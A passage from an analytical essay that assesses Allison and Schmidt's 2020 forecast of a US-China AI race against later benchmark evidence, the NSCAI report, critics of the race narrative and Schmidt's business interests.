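Chan gives a more favourable account of China. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), he calls the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI very seriously but, unlike the leading American labs, mostly don't organise their work around reaching artificial general intelligence. The Chinese government wants AI in factories, schools, clinics and drug research. Rhodium Group reports that the government is targeting 70% penetration of the economy by 2027, but warns that such targets are vague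 and hard to quantify.

Robots are the best evidence for Chan's view. The Chinese company Unitree says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's (2026) report on Stanford's AI Index. Some of that lead is due to China's size, since it has four times as many people as the United States and far more manufacturing. Many industrial robots also repeat fixed movements and use little AI.

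Ding and Chan disagree less than they seem to. Chan mostly describes what Chinese companies and officials are trying to do, and what they have achieved in manufacturing, while Ding measures how widely an earlier digital technology spread through the whole economy. Chan himself credits American start-ups and businesses with spreading AI through the American economy. The United States also leads in AI revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, though this understates how much people use Chinese AI, because low prices and free models reduce the Chinese firms' revenue. On balance, China's advantage in implementation looks real in manufacturing but unproven elsewhere.

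### Chinese originality and the limits of deep learning

Frey and Osborne were right that more data would not put China ahead of the United States, but later developments have weakened some of their reasons. They thought deep learning was nearing its limits. They pointed out that researchers could make an algorithm mistake a school bus for an ostrich by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and that AlphaGo had to play millions of games against itself. Focusing on easy problems with plentiful data, they warned, would bring diminishing returns and perhaps another "AI winter", a period when funding falls sharply. They expected the lead to go to whichever country first taught machines to learn from much less data.

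American companies instead took the lead with models that learned from far more data than those of AlphaGo's time. Frey and Osborne had also suggested that abundant data might be China's "natural resource curse", locking it into wasteful methods. A scarcity of chips had roughly the opposite effect, pushing Chinese labs to become efficient.

Frey and Osborne also underrated Chinese researchers. They described Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu as "merely copies" of American companies, and noted that none of the hundred most-cited patents since 2003 came from China. Yet DeepSeek, the Chinese lab best known abroad, invented a form of sparse attention that other Chinese labs have adopted, and Chan says American researchers recognise Chinese labs' work as innovative. Frey and Osborne could fairly answer that DeepSeek was still improving a design from Google, and that they always accepted China was good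 at such improvements. But these improvements have kept China much closer to the frontier than "merely copies" would suggest.

### Scoring the forecast

Allison and Schmidt expected the United States to keep a narrow lead until late 2024 or August 2025, and China to overtake it quickly after that. Comparing each country's best models tests this forecast only partly, because they were writing about applying AI, but model performance is the part that people have measured best.

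One measure is Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. If a model leads by *d* points, voters should prefer it with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). In May 2023 the best American model had over 1,300 points and the best Chinese one under 1,000, according to Fortune (2026), so voters would have preferred the American model about 85% of the time. By March 2026 the lead had shrunk to 39 points, The Next Web reports, which corresponds to about 56% of votes. The same article gives the gap as 2.7%, but that percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero.

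China was further behind on tests with right answers. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of that index was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives AI models the same questions and estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026, CAISI (2026) found it about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. The newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points to DeepSeek's 800, which means it would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving. The two models were almost level in mathematics contests, but GPT-5.5 scored 78% to DeepSeek's 44% on rewriting software tools in another programming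 language.

The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had made its model look only two months behind. Readers might suspect CAISI of bias because it belongs to one of the two competing governments, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

The gap seems to have narrowed during 2026. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, roughly matched an American model from December 2025, according to CAISI (2026). Import AI (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking skills and found two leading open-weight models, both Chinese, four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

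In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) reports that some analysts thought the gap could now shrink to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* notes that on one independent ranking Kimi K3 trailed only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the frontier at hacking tasks. Most of this evidence fits a lag of about four to six months behind the United States in mid-2026, though it could be shorter for some kinds of work.

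China does lead in open-weight models, which neither Allison and Schmidt nor Frey and Osborne discussed. In July 2026 only two such models scored above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, another combined measure, and both were Chinese. The nearest rival, from Nvidia, scored 38, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). Chan reports that Chinese models have also overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, and that Airbnb relies heavily on one from Alibaba for customer service. Low cost is much of their appeal. This is probably the best example of China pulling ahead in applying AI, and it came from giving models away to foreigners, without the help of data from China's 1.4 billion citizens.

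Allison and Schmidt's forecast was conditional, so they could defend it by pointing out that the United States then changed course, restricting chip exports and spending enormous sums on data centres. This defence has some merit, but it means that the United States held its lead largely through computing power, the input they had ranked below brain power.

Their research forecast is harder to judge. They relied on the Allen Institute's projection that China would lead in the most-cited 1% of AI papers by 2025. China now produces 23.2% of the world's AI publications and files 69.7% of AI patents, according to The Next Web, but these totals don't measure its share of the most-cited 1%. Papers from 2025 have also had little time to collect citations, the same problem Cady and Etzioni raised in 2019 about what was then recent work.

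The United States has more clearly lost ground in talent. Allison and Schmidt expected American companies to recruit the best people from the whole world, while China drew only on its own population. But that population has produced many of the best people. By Chan's account, Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, though some may well have worked in America. The Next Web reports that the migration of AI specialists to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. That figure covers only new arrivals, and researchers who came earlier still give American labs much of their strength.

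## The policy advice and the story of an AI race

Allison and Schmidt hoped to prevent what they predicted, so they ended the essay with five "pointers toward a winning strategy".

1. Americans should wake up to the challenge. Competition will help them, as it helps marathon runners, who go faster in a race than alone.
2. The United States can't be the biggest, so it should be the smartest, by recruiting the most talented people in the world.
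3. It should use the reach of English, the common language of science, business and the web.
4. American companies should extend their early lead in platforms such as Android, YouTube and Facebook.
5. The United States should cooperate with China where neither country can protect itself alone. Climate change is the main example, and Allison and Schmidt "suspect" that limiting AI may be another.

The advice on talent has the most substance. Allison and Schmidt think the brightest 0.0001 percent of people are decisive in advanced technology. That is 7,700 people worldwide, of whom about 1,400 would be Chinese if talent is spread evenly. China would struggle to attract the rest, since by their count only 1,000 foreign-born people became Chinese citizens in the previous year. This is a good argument for open immigration, but they don't name any visa rule they would change.

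The advice on English and on platforms mostly describes advantages the United States already had. English has turned out to help in a way Allison and Schmidt didn't mention. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, a literature review by He and Heeks, lists the dominance of English in training text among the constraints that analysts see on Chinese AI. Allison and Schmidt count the chip designer Arm among American platforms, although it was a British company with a Japanese owner. Android and YouTube belong to Google, so the advice on platforms also suited Schmidt's old company, in which he still had a large stake.

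The pointers include no budget, deadline or proposal for a new agency. They also don't include limits on China's access to chips, an omission that makes sense if brain power matters more than computing power.

### Five questions about an arms race

Just before the pointers, Allison and Schmidt listed five unanswered questions that left them "uneasy". One was whether machines a thousand times smarter than people could cause a catastrophe like those in science fiction. Allison and Schmidt were sceptical, but had seen science fiction become fact faster than they expected. Another was whether small deviations in an AI system could grow into disasters, as the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger feared.

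Allison and Schmidt took their other three questions from the Cold War. In August 1945, they write, President Truman asked his secretary of war, Henry Stimson, to think about sharing the atomic monopoly with the Soviet Union, because America would soon lose it anyway. The effort failed. Allison and Schmidt ask whether the United States and China have reached a second "Stimson moment" and should explore developing military AI together. They also ask whether an AI race would level off in something like mutual assured destruction, the stalemate in which neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed in return, but they couldn't identify an equivalent. Finally, they ask whether the two countries share interests that would justify new versions of the hotline, arms control treaties and the agreement against spreading nuclear weapons.

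These questions are surprising from two people who also call AI "a race the United States can and must win". They answer that rivals can cooperate, as Apple and Samsung do. The two companies compete in the smartphone market, yet Samsung is Apple's largest component supplier. But unlike Apple and Samsung, two armies sharing military AI would have no courts to enforce their contracts, and either could be destroyed if the other cheated.

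The lack of a nuclear-style stalemate in AI is a bigger problem for Allison and Schmidt's hopes of restraint. Once each superpower could survive a first strike and hit back, extra warheads brought little advantage, so both gave up little by limiting them. Allison and Schmidt see no similar limit to the advantage from AI, and they quote Mark Esper's claim that the first country to harness it will have a decisive battlefield advantage "for many, many years". If Esper was right, the leader has good reason to keep going, and the follower should distrust any offer to stop.

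Some Cold War cooperation would still carry over. A hotline protects both sides from accidents and misunderstandings, whoever is ahead. Limits on AI itself would be harder to agree on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. Two governments could therefore disagree about who is stronger, and both could expect to win a war.

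### From the essay to the commission

The NSCAI delivered its final report in March 2021, seven months after the Belfer Center published the essay. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications", a weaker claim than the essay's "full-spectrum peer competitor". The report's chapter *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* went further and accepted that the leading indexes generally put the United States ahead. It gave China "a reasonable chance" of overtaking the United States within a decade. The report may have been more cautious because fifteen commissioners had to agree on the text.

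The commission's proposals were much more specific than the essay's, as the summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* makes clear.

| Subject | Allison and Schmidt, 2020 | NSCAI, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Research money | No figure | $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by 2026 |
| Chips | No policy | Subsidies for American factories, a lead of at least two generations over China, and export controls on chipmaking tools |
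| Talent | Recruit the world's best | Visa and green card reform, thousands of fellowships, and an academy for government technologists |
| Government | No new body | A White House technology council under the vice president, and armed forces ready to use AI by 2025 |
| Dealing with China | Explore limits on AI and joint military development | Regular high-level talks, and a pledge that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons |

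The biggest change is in the advice on chips. Schmidt and Work estimated that reviving American chip manufacturing would cost perhaps $35 billion, and worried that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made most of the world's most advanced chips. They also wrote that cutting-edge work had a "soaring" need for computing power. The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors* reports that the commission wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to refuse, as a rule, licences for advanced chipmaking tools for China. Within a few months, Schmidt had put his name to both an essay that played down computing power and a plan that treated it as a national vulnerability.

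The commission was more cautious than the essay about weapons. It advised against seeking a global ban on autonomous weapons because it thought a ban was neither feasible nor in America's interest. Its summary contains no proposal to develop military AI with China.

Schmidt's part in both texts is enough to explain what they have in common, so the similarities don't show that the essay had any influence. Neither the letter nor the summary mentions the essay. The chapter on competition cites Schmidt, but for a different piece, published in August 2020.

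There is stronger evidence that the commission influenced policy than that the essay did. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that Jason Matheny, one of the commission's members, was among the officials behind the Biden administration's export controls of October 2022. This link is suggestive but not conclusive, because officials get ideas from many places and, according to The Financial Express, American regulators had long tried to keep China's chip industry two generations behind. The essay can't have inspired the chip controls directly, since it didn't propose any.

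The paper's influence is clearest in Allison's own later work. In *The Great Tech Rivalry*, published by the Belfer Center in December 2021, Allison and colleagues wrote that China is now a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in AI "in the words of Eric Schmidt". Allison had first published that phrase under his name alone. If Schmidt was his anonymous collaborator in 2019, the phrase may have been Schmidt's. But Schmidt also reviewed the 2021 report and was listed first among its key sources on AI, so a reader could easily mistake one shared opinion for two independent ones.

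Allison and colleagues reused several of the essay's sentences, along with its misdated venture capital figures. Some of the figures they updated had moved in America's favour. Seven of the twenty most valuable internet companies were Chinese, down from nine, and Apple Pay's American users had doubled to 44 million. They also quoted a February 2020 article in which Schmidt, writing alone, expected China to have better research and wider use of new technology "in the 2030s", a slower timetable than the essay's.

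### Why many people believe in the race

The race narrative doesn't depend on the essay, and people in both American parties accept it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing where the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

Allison and Schmidt's strongest reason is military. They give the example of a fighter pilot, who has to observe, orient, decide and act. The pilot who completes this cycle faster wins, and AI can do it many times faster than a person. The leading country will also be the first to learn which weapons AI has made obsolete. British admirals underestimated submarines until 1914, when one German submarine sank three cruisers in a morning, and by then Britain had spent its money on battleships. Drone swarms might similarly make aircraft carriers obsolete.

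Believers in an AI race also fear the spread of authoritarian government. Schmidt and Work call AI a "values competition" because China uses it for surveillance and repression at home and increasingly abroad. Beraja and colleagues found that police contracts made Chinese face recognition firms more likely to export, which gives this fear some support.

Allison and colleagues also illustrate the danger of complacency by recalling that in 1999 America's National Academies published a preview of the coming century's technology in which China hardly mattered. Time magazine had earlier declared that China couldn't become an industrial giant in the twenty-first century because it had too many people and too small an economy. CNAS's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) welcomed the NSCAI report as the start of a "much-needed" national technology strategy.

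Americans have also made the opposite mistake of overestimating a rival. He and Heeks quote a reminder that inflated estimates of Soviet strength led officials to base policy on a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", neither of which existed. So history supports taking China seriously, but we can't tell from it how alarmed to be.

### What the critics object to

Critics worry about who uses the race narrative and what it might cause. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued in 2023 that industry was using it to resist regulation. A press photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021, twelve former security officials warned that antitrust bills would hurt America in its technology contest with China. Politico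 found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

The AI Now Institute discusses Schmidt's commission and the Special Competitive Studies Project, the private group he founded to continue its work, rather than the essay. But the essay fits the pattern, since it treats privacy law and antitrust action as handicaps for American AI. The institute answers this well by pointing out that China was tightening its own data protection rules and fining Alibaba and Tencent. That weakens the idea that regulation holds back only the United States, though it doesn't make China any less of a competitor.

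Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu and colleagues extended this criticism in an unpublished 2026 paper, *When the Chips Are Down*, which is the basis of the Transformer article. They trace how technology companies promoted the race. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won large military contracts, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement headed "America Must Win the AI War".

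Anthropic has used the story of an AI race to argue for tighter limits on chip sales to China, and Nvidia has used it to argue for selling more. A government therefore can't decide its chip policy just by accepting that there is a race.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's larger worry is that the narrative could become self-fulfilling. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is seeking permanent dominance through superhuman AI, they will have a reason to start the race that Americans believe is already under way. Transformer notes that China's main AI plan doesn't mention artificial general intelligence and that the government has made no concerted effort to concentrate computing power, which a serious state programme would require. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that America's new AI plan, which opens with a race for "global dominance", made it harder to argue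 for safety rules in China. This is only one person's account, but the effect described is plausible.

This criticism applies less to Allison and Schmidt than to people who came after them. Allison and Schmidt were writing about a race to apply AI, and China's plan includes many ambitions to apply it.

In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney argues that talk of an AI arms race borrows its imagery from the "clash of civilizations", which treats China and the West as natural opposites, and from older Western fears of being overrun or controlled by China. McInerney also sees parallels with American alarm about Japanese technology in the 1980s, a time of rising anti-Asian violence, according to He and Heeks. McInerney is writing about the wider narrative, but the same objection could be made to some of Allison and Schmidt's language. They explain Chinese surveillance partly by what Chinese people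 "culturally" embrace, and they describe the workers who clean China's data as "a cadre of grunts". Their case doesn't need either remark, and using face recognition as the Party does would be just as worrying in any other country.

Only He and Heeks, among these critics, discuss the essay itself. They cite it as an example of the view that China's size gives it an advantage, and they counter that view by pointing to China's shortage of computing power, its lack of top researchers and the effects of censorship. They also report that scholars dispute Allison's theory of rising and ruling powers. Several have found flaws in his choice of historical cases, and others think international institutions can make a peaceful transition more likely.

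### Schmidt's investments

Schmidt's business interests made him an awkward source for this advice. According to He and Heeks, critics said Schmidt followed a "two-track approach", warning Washington about China to win government funding while pursuing connections and investments in China's AI industry. He and Heeks are passing on other people's findings and don't examine the investments themselves.

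In October 2022, CNBC reported that Schmidt had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the NSCAI. CNBC found no sign that he had broken ethics rules. His spokesperson said he had complied with all disclosure requirements, but the public could not see those disclosures.

Schmidt was not the only commissioner with a stake in the outcome. The heads of Oracle and of Amazon's cloud business also served, and two members, from Google and Microsoft, abstained from two chapters over perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat. These interests are a good reason to check Schmidt's claims against those of people who had less to gain. They don't make his argument wrong, since someone who sincerely expects AI to change the world may well both invest in it and warn about it.

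### Where Allison and Schmidt went next

Both men later gave more attention to the essay's questions about restraint. In October 2023 Kissinger and Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in Foreign Affairs. They argued that the United States and China should start talking about the dangers of AI without waiting for a crisis, and urged Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to raise the subject at their next meeting. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2021 the NSCAI had recommended seeking such a commitment from China.

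Schmidt later proposed an answer to the question about mutual assured destruction. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), he, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang opposed a crash programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A congressional commission had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project months earlier. They warned that rivals would try to stop such a project. A state that feared permanent domination could sabotage the leader's work, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. They called the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction" and thought it could discourage any country from racing to take control.

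This is an odd position for Wang, whose advertisement had appeared less than two months earlier. The stalemate is also less stable than the nuclear one. Nuclear deterrence works because each side can retaliate after an attack, while sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. Each government would need to know how close the other was, but AI progress is hard to measure from outside, and a wrong guess could start the war that the threat of sabotage was supposed to prevent.

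Schmidt was still worried about China in August 2025, when he and the researcher Selina Xu argued in The New York Times that Silicon Valley's fixation on superhuman AI could make the United States lose ground to China, which was concentrating on applying existing AI.
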